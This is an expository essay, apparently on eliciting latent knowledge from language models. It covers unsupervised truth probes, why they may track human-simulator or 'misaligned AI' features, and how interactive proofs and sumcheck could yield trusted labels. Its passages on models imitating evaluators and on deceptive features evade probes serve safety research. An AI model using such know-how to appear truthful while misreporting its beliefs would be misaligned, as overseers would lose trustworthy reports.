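# Widening the set of verifiable questions with interactive proofs, spot checks and costly computation

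## Why would anyone want answers that can be checked but not found by people?

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows rather than what it tends to say. Developers train a large language model to predict text, then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Neither kind of training directly rewards truth. A model that predicts human writing well will reproduce common misconceptions, and a model rewarded for answers that look right will sometimes produce wrong answers that look right. The model's internal state may still contain the correct information.

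*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard illustration of the problem. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the prediction model may contain information that the footage hides and that people would like to ask about. If they train a component to answer their questions, it may become a direct translator, which reports what the model internally represents, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the footage alone. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses this distinction to frame the problem.

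### Reading a belief from activations

One response is to examine the model's internal computation instead of relying on its answers. When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for instance, the probability that the sentence is true. In the simplest case, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the quantity measured along that direction is called a feature. Researchers usually fit the weights on sentences that people have labelled true or false, which doesn't help with questions that people cannot answer.

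Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fitted a probe with no labels at all. They took a yes-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and wrote it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Exactly one of the two versions is true. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the "Yes" and "No" versions. Their method, contrast-consistent search, chooses the weights that make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

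(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The right-hand term rules out returning one half for everything. Before fitting, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe is less likely to just detect the last word.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe reached 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe fitted with labels gave 83.7%. A more informative test used prompts full of wrong answers, which models tend to imitate. On UnifiedQA, these prompts cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed about the same (82.1% before, 83.8% after). So in that model, at least, the probe had found something other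 than a copy of the output. The misleading prompts barely affected most of the other models, so the test shows little about them.

### Why consistency alone returns several candidates

The rule that a statement and its negation must disagree is very weak, because any division of the questions into two groups passes the test perfectly, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this in a few lines. For any such division, h is defined as 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h then gives two probabilities that add up to one, and the smaller of them is zero, so both terms of the sum are zero.

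The theorem leaves open whether fitting would ever produce such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this experimentally. They added the opinion of a character called Alice, positive or negative at random, to each of a set of film reviews, then fitted label-free probes that should have detected the review's sentiment. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment. Adding random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each review was enough to reduce accuracy on sentiment to chance. The researchers concede that the Alice probe may detect only whether two words in the prompt match, rather than a simulated opinion.

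A label-free search therefore yields candidate features, quantities that behave like truth on the statements researchers have tested so far. One may track what is true, or at least what the model represents as true, and another may track what a person would say. Even for a single feature, the consistency rule does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and kept the better one, so they used one bit of information from the labels.

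Newer methods have not removed the difficulty. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) searched for labels that are consistent with each other and that the model can predict from one another. Training on these labels matched training on correct ones in two tests, on school mathematics and common misconceptions. When they secretly defined a good poem as one containing the word "sun", the method did no better than guessing, because the model would not come up with that concept by itself. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a model political statements and asked which were factually correct. Nearly every method they tried returned labels that fitted the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Combining consistency with labels from an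 easier task helped only partly.

### Burns's proposal and the replies

Collin Burns anticipated part of this in December 2022, when he published a plan for future models that know more than people do. He guessed that such a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. On a random question, it is useful to compute whether the statement is true, and perhaps whether a human would think so, but it is hardly useful to compute whether Bill Gates would. A refined version of the search could list all these features, for example by finding one and then looking for another that is uncorrelated with it. If the model's own belief is on the list, the remaining task is to identify it. Identifying one of N candidates takes log₂ N bits of information. Burns imagined needing 1 to 3 bits, or two to eight candidates, and added that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably make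 little difference.

Burns hoped to supply those bits without labels, mainly by posing questions so hard that no person has a view on them. A feature for "what a human would say" should then stay near 50/50, while a feature for what the model believes should give a definite answer. One commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, so a simulation of them would be confident too. Burns answered that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. He was less sure about another candidate, "what a misaligned AI would say", which would also be confident. He speculated that lying takes deliberation and leaves traces, so it should be easier to predict where this candidate departs from the truth by using its own representations than by using the honest ones. He presented this as a rough sketch, and it is a guess about the internals of models that do not exist yet.

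Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report, replied that the line between supervised and unsupervised methods matters less than Burns supposed. In his view, both work if the model represents truth in a simple way, and both have difficulty if it does not. He thought that adding any available labels can only improve the odds, but that a method that needs them to perform well is probably overfitting. He left open whether to train the probe with consistency and validate it with labels, or do the reverse. Burns agreed about validating with labels but could not see how the reverse would work in practice.

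Kaarel Hänni, writing for a group of six researchers, treats a label as one more condition that a feature must meet, like the negation rule. The fewer conditions it takes to pin down a concept, the more natural that concept is for the model. An alternative to Burns's plan is then to use consistency to produce a shortlist of features, so that trusted labels only have to choose among them. A trusted label is a true-or-false answer whose correctness does not depend on trusting the model under study.

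All this assumes that the list is short. An early critic, R. Huben, thought it might run to hundreds, because language models are good at playing roles and could hold a version of the truth for every political creed. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that anything built to predict internet text would benefit from features for the beliefs of different parties, cultures, superstitions and famous people. Another commenter imagined a model that stores d unrelated facts on d separate axes, with each fact and its negation at opposite ends. Any assignment of plus and minus signs to the axes would then obey the negation rule, so there would be 2ᵈ truth-like features, and specifying one would take d bits. The commenter did not expect real models to look like this, but did expect them to store facts in bundles, such as those that one party accepts and another rejects, which would multiply the features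 in a similar way. Someone pointed out in reply that a model cannot compute more useful quantities than its parameters allow. The two were partly counting different things, since the commenter counted directions that would pass the test and the person replying counted quantities that the model actually uses.

Recent measurements are some evidence against a very short list. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the same model can contain truth directions that are valid across many domains and others that are valid in only one, and that probes that transfer well elsewhere fail on sycophantic lies. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that classify simple facts almost perfectly but, at layers 4 to 10, almost always mistake true for false and false for true when the same facts are negated. Neither paper counts the features in a model with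 superhuman knowledge, which is the case Burns had in mind.

### Labels that tell the candidates apart

Most labels can't help us choose between candidate features such as "what is true" and "what a person would say". If the question is whether Paris is the capital of France, both features return yes, so the correct label fits both. A million more labels of the same kind wouldn't help us choose.

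Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of this for training by feedback. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. A model trained on these labels may learn to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. The difference appears only later, on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method does not favour one system over another that performs equally well, it may produce a model that imitates the engineer. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, because every fully capable model then ends up imitating the engineer. These theorems concern feedback on a model's behaviour and do not rule out choosing between probes, but they rest on the same ambiguity.

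It would help to have a question on which the two features disagree and whose answer people can establish. A simulation of people should have any answer that people can find, so the question needs an answer that people can check but not find. Such questions can exist because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it.

RSA-260 is a 260-digit number, the product of two large primes. *New RSA number factored* (Cook) explains that it belongs to a series of challenge numbers for gauging the security of a widely used form of encryption. Eric Lu factored it on 3 September 2026. The day before, a member of the public could only have guessed whether the second-to-last digit of the larger factor was odd. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) gives that factor, which ends in 79, so the digit is 7, which is odd. Scientific American notes that confirming the factor takes one division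 on a calculator.

On twenty questions of this sort, a feature that tracks human guesses would be right about ten times, and one that tracks the beliefs of a model able to factor the numbers would be right every time. This is a stricter test than the one Burns proposed, which looked only at whether a feature was confident. Checking the answer also shows whether a confident feature is wrong. If the model can't solve the problem, both features would be right about half the time, and the question wouldn't help tell them apart.

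The factor in this example is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a fast procedure can check. A powerful but untrusted prover supplies the factor, and a weak but trusted verifier does the division. The model under study can itself be the prover, because the result of the division does not depend on who proposed the factor.

A check's completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. Its soundness error is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Division has perfect completeness and a soundness error of zero, but many useful checks accept some risk in return for less work. Suppose a prover claims that 89 × 97 = 9,788, and the verifier only compares the remainders when both sides are divided by a prime drawn at random from 3, 5, 7 and 11. The correct product is 8,633, so the claim is off by 1,155.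 Since 1,155 is 3 × 5 × 7 × 11, the false claim passes every time and the soundness error is 1. If the verifier instead draws from the first hundred primes and accepts only totals below 10,000, a false total can pass for at most five of them. This lowers the soundness error to 5%, and a second independent draw lowers it to 0.25%.

Many questions lack certificates, and certificates have another limit as a source of trusted labels. A feature that tracks what the checking procedure would output matches the truth on every question people can check, so these labels cannot rule it out. Whether success on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones is a separate matter.

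Three methods can extend the set of verifiable questions beyond those with short certificates. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover random questions, which lets it confirm claims it could not settle alone. In a spot check, the verifier tests a few randomly chosen parts of a long computation instead of the whole. Researchers can also pose a question first and only afterwards run the large computation that answers it. It is still unclear whether any of these methods brings us closer to verifying answers to the questions that matter, such as whether someone has tampered with the cameras.

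## Which questions can a short certificate not settle?

Computer scientists classify questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with the length of the question, n. Work that grows like n² or n³ is polynomial and counts as manageable, while work that grows like 2ⁿ soon exceeds the capacity of any computer. The class P contains the yes-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time, given the right certificate. More exactly, a family of questions is in NP if there is a polynomial p and a checking program C that takes a question x of length n and a proposed certificate w, stops within p(n) steps, and meets two conditions:

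- if the answer to x is "yes", C accepts at least one w;
- if the answer to x is "no", C rejects every w.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A list of 300 names is a certificate, and checking it takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Finding such a list is much harder, because a network of three billion people contains more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

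### Certificates prove only one of the two answers

One passing certificate proves a "yes", but a "no" means that every possible certificate fails. If a prover names 300 people as mutual friends and two of them turn out not to be friends, the checker has ruled out only that group. Getting no list doesn't settle the question either, because the network may contain no such group, or the prover may have missed it or withheld it. When the prover is the model under study, counting a missing certificate as a "no" would make the label only as trustworthy as the model.

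This is a problem for anyone assembling a set of labelled statements, which needs both true and false ones. If every statement is true, a feature that is high on any sentence fits the labels as well as one that tracks truth. Negation can supply false statements, since once the checker has accepted a group of 300, "this network contains no such group" is a trusted falsehood. But then every true statement in the set asserts that a solution exists and every false one denies it, so a feature that only registers the word "no" would also fit the labels. The "Banana" and "Shed" experiment makes this a realistic worry. The set still lacks a false statement that a solution exists.

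The question about RSA-260 avoids the problem. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so the factor proves whether its second-to-last digit is odd or even. The same method works for any puzzle that the checker knows has exactly one solution. But a label set made only of digits of factors would be narrow, and a feature that fits it might not track truth in other domains.

Researchers can also build a puzzle around its answer. They could sort the members of an invented network into 299 teams and add friendships only between people on different teams. Any group of mutual friends then has at most one person from each team, so the list of teams is a short proof that no group of 300 exists. To make the statement true, they would plant a group of 300 mutual friends in another network. But the two kinds of network may differ in some detectable way, such as how many friends people have,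 and a feature could follow that difference instead of the answer. Many networks with no group of 300 also can't be divided into teams this way, so the method doesn't settle the question for networks in general.

### When the claim is that no solution exists

The class coNP contains the yes-no questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. "Is this network free of groups of 300 mutual friends?" is in coNP because a single such group proves that the answer is "no". To confirm a "yes", a checker has to rule out every group of 300.

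*Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), notes from a course at MIT, gives another example, the question of whether two diagrams, each made of n points joined by lines, are the same diagram drawn differently. If they are, a list that pairs their points so that the lines match proves it. The obvious way to show that they are different is to try all n! pairings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 points. No short written proof is apparent, although a verifier that can ask a prover random questions can easily confirm the difference.

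Claims of this kind can still have long certificates, and computers now produce very long ones. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) shows that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. A computer can check a valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second. For 7,825 the claim is that every division fails, so there is no comparable example to check.

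The researchers turned the problem into a logical formula in which a true-or-false variable records each number's group. Each triple adds two conditions, called clauses, which require at least one of its numbers to be in group A and at least one to be in group B. A program called a SAT solver then searches for values that satisfy all the clauses. If it finds none, it can output a refutation, a chain of further clauses that ends in a contradiction.

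A small example shows how a checker tests a refutation. Suppose a formula has four clauses: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The refutation adds one clause, "x". The checker tests this by assuming that x is false. Then "x or y" forces y to be true and "x or not y" forces it to be false, so x must be true. With x true, the other two clauses force y to be both true and false, so the formula has no solution. The format that Heule and colleagues used also allows a step that discards some solutions, as long as it cannot discard the last one. They needed this step to assume that the number 2,520 is in group A, which is harmless because the two groups are interchangeable.

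Every valid division of the numbers below 7,825 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 fits in neither group. This final contradiction is easy to state, but nearly all the work is in proving that the four numbers must be divided this way. The researchers split the problem into a million cases, refuted each one, and proved that the cases cover every possibility.

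The search took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 cores. The refutation occupies almost 200 terabytes, at least a hundred million times the size of the formula. Ordinary compression reduced it only to 14 terabytes, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided up the cases. Rebuilding the refutation from this file takes about 13,000 hours and checking it takes another 16,000, so the checker saves only a sixth of the work of solving the problem from scratch.

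The check does remove the need to trust the solver. Heule and colleagues had tuned the solver's rules for choosing cases by hand, which cut the expected search from 300,000 hours to 35,000, but a faulty refutation would fail the check however clever the search was. Readers still have to trust a much simpler checking program and the 19 lines of code that write out the formula. The result also gives the label set something it lacked, a true claim and a false one that differ only in a number. "The numbers up to 7,824 can be divided in this way" is true and the same sentence with 7,825 is false, so no feature that responds only to the wording can separate them. Both answers have been public since 2016, so this pair would not separate truth from what a well-read person would say, but a new pair might, for a similar amount of computation.

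Nobody has shown that a proof must take 200 terabytes, and Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable one exists. More generally, if some proof format gave every unsatisfiable formula a refutation of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP.

### Counting, games and long runs

Finding one valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 does little to show how many there are. One solution that Heule and colleagues found leaves 1,567 of the numbers that occur in triples free to go in either group, so there are at least 2¹⁵⁶⁷ divisions, a number with 472 digits. The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", consists of problems of counting exactly how many solutions an NP problem has. A prover could show that there are at least five divisions by listing five, but a list of 2¹⁵⁶⁷ divisions would not fit in any computer. Even if it did, proving the list complete would again mean proving that no further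 solution exists.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose each of n workers can do some of n jobs. A fast program can assign everyone a different job they can do, if such an assignment exists. The number of such assignments is the permanent of the table of workers and jobs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) recounts that Leslie Valiant proved computing the permanent is as hard as any problem in #P. Seinosuke Toda later showed that a program able to count solutions in one step could quickly answer every question in NP and coNP, and many that seem harder.

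Games add another kind of difficulty. Suppose two players take turns putting any unused number from 1 to 7,825 into either group, and whoever first completes a triple within a group loses. Someone must lose within 7,825 moves, because every division of all the numbers leaves a triple in at least one group. The claim that the first player can always win means that there is an opening move such that for every reply there is a next move, for every reply to that there is another, and so on until the opponent loses. A winning strategy written out in full needs an answer to everything the opponent might do. The opponent has 15,648 possible first replies, and after five replies there are already more than 10²⁰ sequences of replies to cover.

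Questions about who wins a game with a reasonable limit on its length belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the memory for the next, so it never stores much more than the current game. Gozon and Tian's standard example, TQBF, amounts to a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula and one of them wants it to come out true. Every question in PSPACE translates into a game of this form. If a question is in PSPACE, so is its negation, but this doesn't help with labels, because proving that the second player can always win takes a strategy as large as one for the first player. Even so, Gozon and Tian explain that a verifier can confirm any claim in PSPACE by questioning a prover.

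The last kind of question involves no search. An example is what a given program, run on a given input, will have printed after a trillion steps. A checker can answer this by running the program, which takes about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. A thousand such labels would take a single processor about twelve days. A prover could supply a log of every step, but reading the log would take the checker about as long as rerunning the program. The number of steps also grows much faster than the length of the question. One trillion takes 13 digits to write, and every extra digit makes the run ten times longer. When the step limit is part of the question, the problem therefore belongs to EXP, the class of yes-no questions (such as "is the last digit printed a 7?") that a program can answer in exponential time. With no step limit, no procedure can determine in every case whether a program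 ever stops.

| Question | Class | What a checker working alone would need | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this network contain 300 mutual friends? | NP | A list of 300 names | The prover searches, and the checker makes 44,850 look-ups |
| Is it impossible to divide the numbers up to 7,825 without a triple? | coNP | A refutation, which may be enormous | The solver takes 35,000 hours and the checker 16,000, or 29,000 from the compressed file |
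| How many valid divisions of the numbers up to 7,824 are there? | #P | A proof that the count includes every solution and nothing else | The prover counts, and the checker may have to do nearly as much |
| Can the first player always win the triples game? | PSPACE | A reply to every possible line of play | The prover works out the strategy, and the checker has to go through it |
| What has this program printed after a trillion steps? | EXP, if the limit is part of the question | A full log, or a second run | The checker repeats the whole computation |

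### What is proved and what is only believed

Every question in P is also in NP and coNP, every question in either of those is in PSPACE, and every question in PSPACE is in EXP. Counting fits within PSPACE because a program can try the candidates one by one and keep a running total. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXP differ. An exponential-time program can simulate any polynomial-time program on a suitable input and then give the opposite answer, so no polynomial-time program can match it on every input. So there is no general shortcut for predicting what long computations will do. Nobody has proved where the gap between P and EXP lies. As far as anyone has shown, P, NP, coNP and PSPACE could all be the same class.

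*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P and NP are different. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in this at 96% on 24 November 2026. It had fallen from 97% to 95% after a stronger hardness assumption was refuted, then risen again. The next day he wrote that he felt a proof was not far off. Fortnow, on Computational Complexity, agreed on 3 December that the classes differ but did not expect a proof in his lifetime, because he saw no good approach. The belief that NP and coNP differ is also unproved. If P and NP were equal, a program could answer any question in coNP by answering its opposite and swapping "yes" and "no", so a proof that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P and NP do.

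The closest recent result concerns counting. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that no polynomial-size algebraic circuit, which can only add and multiply, can compute the permanent. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, and Computational Complexity explains that the result does not separate the traditional complexity classes. Whether a program can compute the permanent in polynomial time remains open.

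For trusted labels, much depends on whether P and NP differ in practice. With a fast, usable method for every problem in NP, people could find any answer they could check. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that the two could differ while existing solvers do well on the cases people care about. A proof either way would therefore not settle whether a particular puzzle is a good source of labels, which depends on the methods available at the time. In 2015, the best published division of the whole numbers into two groups, with no Pythagorean triple in either, stopped at 7,664. A division up to 7,824 would have been easy to check, but nobody published one until the following year.

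## How can a weak checker confirm a claim by asking questions?

A certificate is a single message that the checker reads without questioning the prover. If the checker can also toss coins and ask the prover questions, it can confirm many claims for which nobody knows a short certificate. This exchange is called an interactive proof. The simplest example uses the two diagrams that seemed to require a search through all n! pairings of their points.

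Suppose that diagram A is a hexagon and diagram B is two separate triangles. Each has six points and six lines, and two lines meet at every point, so simple counts don't tell them apart. A prover claims that no pairing of A's points with B's makes the lines match. Mathematicians call such diagrams graphs, and the claim is one of graph non-isomorphism. The verifier tests it like this:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose A or B.
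2. It renumbers the points of the chosen diagram at random and sends the prover the resulting list of lines.
3. The prover replies "A" or "B".
4. If the reply is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise it starts again with a new toss and a new shuffle.

If the claim is true, the shuffled diagram matches only one of the originals, and a capable prover can always work out which. Here it could start at any point and follow the lines, which lead back to the start after three steps in a triangle and six in the hexagon. If the claim is false, A and B are the same diagram drawn differently. Shuffling A or B then produces each possible list of lines equally often, so the list contains no information about the coin flip. However powerful the prover is, its reply is right with probability one half. The probability that it replies correctly in all of 20 rounds is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

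Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson introduced this protocol in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, when nobody had an efficient way to prove that two graphs differ. The verifier only shuffles points and checks each reply against its coin flip, without comparing the diagrams itself. The coin flip has to stay hidden, because a prover that could see it, or predict it from a poor random number generator, would pass every time.

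This gives researchers a trusted label for a statement of the form "no such pairing exists". When a pairing does exist, the prover can send it as an ordinary certificate. So a label set can include both true and false instances of the sentence "the points of A and B can be paired so that the lines match", which wasn't possible with the groups of 300 mutual friends. The error is small enough for this purpose, since the chance that even one of a thousand false claims would pass is less than 0.1%. A rejection provides no label, because the prover may just be too weak to tell the diagrams apart.

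The labels are only useful if people could not have worked out the answers without the prover. According to *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026), nobody has shown that deciding whether two graphs match is in P, or that it is among the hardest problems in NP. In *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026) reduced the worst-case time to n^O(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than n!. For 1,000 points, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ and n! is about 10²⁵⁶⁷, although the O allows a constant factor that could make the exponent larger. They say the difficult cases are graphs in which large sets of points still look alike after simple tests, such as counting each point's neighbours. Researchers would have to draw their questions from those cases.

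### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Shuffling works for diagrams but not for most other claims. Suppose a prover claims that a logical formula with 100 variables has no solution. The verifier could try some random values, but it would almost certainly miss a single solution among the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Rewriting the formula as a polynomial solves this problem, because a false claim about one combination then leads to errors almost everywhere.

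The translation writes 1 for true and 0 for false, and then uses three rules:

- "not a" becomes 1 − a;
- "a and b" becomes ab;
- "a or b" becomes a + b − ab.

Take the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)". The rules turn it into

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₃)

P equals 1 for every solution and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones, so adding P over all eight combinations counts the solutions. If x₁ is false, x₂ must be true and x₃ can be either. If x₁ is true, x₃ must be true and x₂ can be either. So the formula has four solutions.

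Unlike the formula, P also has a value when x₁ is 7. To keep the numbers small, the verifier and prover work modulo 101, replacing every result with its remainder after division by 101. For example, 162 and −40 both become 61. Because 101 is prime, two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, agree at no more than d of the 101 possible values. So if d is small, a wrong polynomial from the prover differs from the correct one at almost every value, and a test at a random value will probably expose it.

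### Counting the solutions in three rounds

The sumcheck protocol lets the checker confirm the total without adding up all the terms. Each round replaces one variable with a random number, until the checker has only one value of P left to check.

The prover begins by claiming that the total is 4. The verifier asks for the polynomial in x₁ that results from adding up P over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃. Adding the left-hand bracket over x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gives 1 + x₁, and adding the right-hand bracket over x₃ = 0 and x₃ = 1 gives 2 − x₁. An honest prover therefore sends their product:

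g₁(x₁) = 2 + x₁ − x₁²

This equals 2 at both x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, which are the numbers of solutions with x₁ false and with x₁ true. They add up to 4, as claimed. The verifier still can't tell whether g₁ is the right polynomial, so it picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and computes g₁(7) = 2 + 7 − 49 = −40, which is 61 modulo 101. The claim is now that P adds up to 61 over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃ when x₁ is 7.

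In the next round the prover sends a polynomial in x₂. With x₁ = 7, the left-hand bracket is 7 − 6x₂. The right-hand bracket is −6 + 7x₃, which adds up to −5 over the two values of x₃. The product is −35 + 30x₂, or

g₂(x₂) = 66 + 30x₂

The values of g₂ at 0 and 1 are 66 and 96, which sum to 162, or 61 modulo 101, as required. The verifier picks 10 and gets g₂(10) = 366, or 63 modulo 101.

Only x₃ is left. With x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 10, the left-hand bracket is 7 + 10 − 70 = −53, so the honest message is −53(−6 + 7x₃), or

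g₃(x₃) = 15 + 33x₃

The values of g₃ at 0 and 1 are 15 and 48, which add up to 63. The verifier picks 20 and gets g₃(20) = 675, which is 69 modulo 101.

The verifier can now check this number without help by putting 7, 10 and 20 into the original P. It gets (−53)(134) = −7,102, which also reduces to 69, so it accepts. This saves little work for three variables, but for a formula with 100 variables the verifier needs only 100 short rounds and one evaluation of P, while direct counting needs 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

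### A prover that claims five solutions

A prover that claims 5 can't send the true g₁, because the values of g₁ at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It has to send a different polynomial, of degree at most two because the verifier rejects anything higher. Its best option is a polynomial that agrees with g₁ at two values, such as 2 + 3x₁ − 2x₁², which agrees with it at 0 and 2. If the verifier picks 0 or 2, the remaining claim is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on and pass. If the verifier picks 7, the false polynomial gives 26 and the true one gives 61, so the prover has to defend another false claim, with one fewer variable.

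| Step | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed number of solutions | 4 | 5 |
| Polynomial in x₁ | 2 + x₁ − x₁² | 2 + 3x₁ − 2x₁² |
| Its values at 0 and 1, added | 4 | 5 |
| Its value at 7 | 61 | 26 |
| Polynomial in x₂ | 66 + 30x₂ | 66 − 5x₂ |
| Its values at 0 and 1, added | 61 | 26 |
| Its value at 10 | 63 | 16 |
| Polynomial in x₃ | 15 + 33x₃ | 15 − 14x₃ |
| Its values at 0 and 1, added | 63 | 16 |
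| Its value at 20 | 69 | 38 |
| P(7, 10, 20), which the verifier calculates | 69 | 69 |
| Result | Accept | Reject |

The dishonest prover passes every test except the last, which it can pass only if it gets a lucky challenge in some round. The probability of this is at most 2/101 in the round for x₁, because the polynomials have degree two, and at most 1/101 in each of the rounds for x₂ and x₃, because P has degree one in those variables. The soundness error is therefore at most 4/101, or about 4%.

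A larger prime makes the error much smaller. With 2⁶¹ − 1 in place of 101, the error falls below 2 in 10¹⁸, while the numbers only grow from three digits to nineteen. Babai, Fortnow and Lund show in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that for a polynomial in m variables, with degree at most d in each, the error is at most md divided by the number of values the verifier can choose from. The prime must also be larger than the largest possible count. Modulo 3, for instance, the verifier could not distinguish a claim of 4 solutions from a claim of 1 or 7.

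If the verifier accepts that a formula has four solutions, that one conversation lets researchers label the sentence with "four" true and the same sentence with "five" false. The two sentences differ only in a number, like the statements about 7,824 and 7,825. A prover can also use the protocol to show that a formula has no solutions, and every claim in coNP can be put in that form. In principle, then, a verifier could use at most 7,825 rounds to confirm that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot be divided without a triple, instead of reading a 200-terabyte refutation. The protocol would need a prime of about 2,400 digits, which a computer can handle easily.

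### Why the verifier needs both coins and conversation

If the verifier tossed no coins, a prover could predict every question, write out the whole conversation in advance, and give it to the verifier to check as an ordinary certificate. Goldreich and colleagues point out that interactive proofs without coin tosses therefore cover exactly the questions in NP, however long the conversation lasts.

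Coins without conversation are not enough for sumcheck either, because conversation makes the prover commit to each polynomial before it learns the next challenge. If a dishonest prover knew in advance that the first challenge would be 7, it could send 88 + 32x₁ − x₁². The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 are 88 and 18 modulo 101, which add up to the false claim of 5, and its value at 7 is 61, the same as for the true polynomial. The prover could then be honest in the remaining rounds and pass.

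The sumcheck verifier can toss its coins in full view, as long as it does so after the prover's message. Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, cites a theorem of Goldwasser and Sipser that any interactive proof with secret coins can be converted into one with public coins, even though secret coins seem essential for the two diagrams.

The number of rounds matters too. Babai had shown that a protocol with any fixed number of rounds can prove no more than one with a single random challenge and a single reply. If that were enough for every claim in coNP, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of complexity classes above NP and coNP, would collapse to one of its lower levels. Most theorists consider this unlikely. Sumcheck avoids the limit because its number of rounds grows with the number of variables.

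### From counting solutions to winning games

The protocol grew out of a method for confirming permanents, such as the number of ways to give each of n workers a different job. In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) used the fact that the permanent of an n-by-n table is a weighted sum of the permanents of n tables, each with one row and one column fewer. The prover states these n permanents, and the verifier checks that their weighted sum equals the claimed value. If the sum matches but the original claim is false, at least one of the new claims must also be false.

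Checking each of these n claims separately would soon leave too many claims to check, so the verifier merges them two at a time. Given tables C and D, it asks the prover for the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x. This polynomial should equal the permanent of C at x = 0 and of D at x = 1. The verifier then picks a random value of x and keeps only the table for that value. If the prover lied about C or D, its claim about the new table is almost certainly false too. The tables shrink until only one number remains, which the verifier can check. With a prime p larger than n!, a false claim passes with probability below n³/p.

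The verifier does only a polynomial amount of simple arithmetic, much less than any known method needs to compute a permanent. Given the November 2026 proofs about the permanent, a verifier can even confirm a value that no polynomial-size algebraic circuit could compute. Aaronson gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. This is far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes.

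Counting is as hard as any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so Lund and colleagues had proved that every problem in the hierarchy has an interactive proof. Shamir (1992) then showed, in *IP = PSPACE*, that interactive proofs also cover all games like the one with triples. IP is the class of yes-no questions whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs, and the title means that this class is exactly PSPACE.

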